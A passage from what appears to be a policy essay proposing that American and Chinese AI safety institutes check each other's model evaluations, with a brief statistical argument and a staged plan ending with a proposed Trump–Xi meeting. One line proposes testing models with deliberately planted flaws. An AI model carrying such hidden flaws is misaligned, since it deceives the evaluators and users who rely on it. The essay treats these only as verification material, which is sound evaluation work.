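or 2.5 points. The difference combines four scores, so its standard error is twice as large, at five points, if the scores are independent. A difference of 20 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and anything above about ten would deserve an explanation.

If the institutes agreed on published models, they could move on to models with planted flaws. The hardest stage would be testing an unreleased model from each country on its developer's premises, with the other country's scientists present. If that worked even once, Beijing would find it much harder to dismiss the Californian finding as an American trick, and Washington would find it harder to dismiss a Chinese finding. If the institutes disagreed about published models, negotiators would know before signing that neither government could rely on the other's testers.

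Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could commission the first stage through the dialogue they have already set up. It would be a good sign if the Chinese summary of the meeting mentioned it too.
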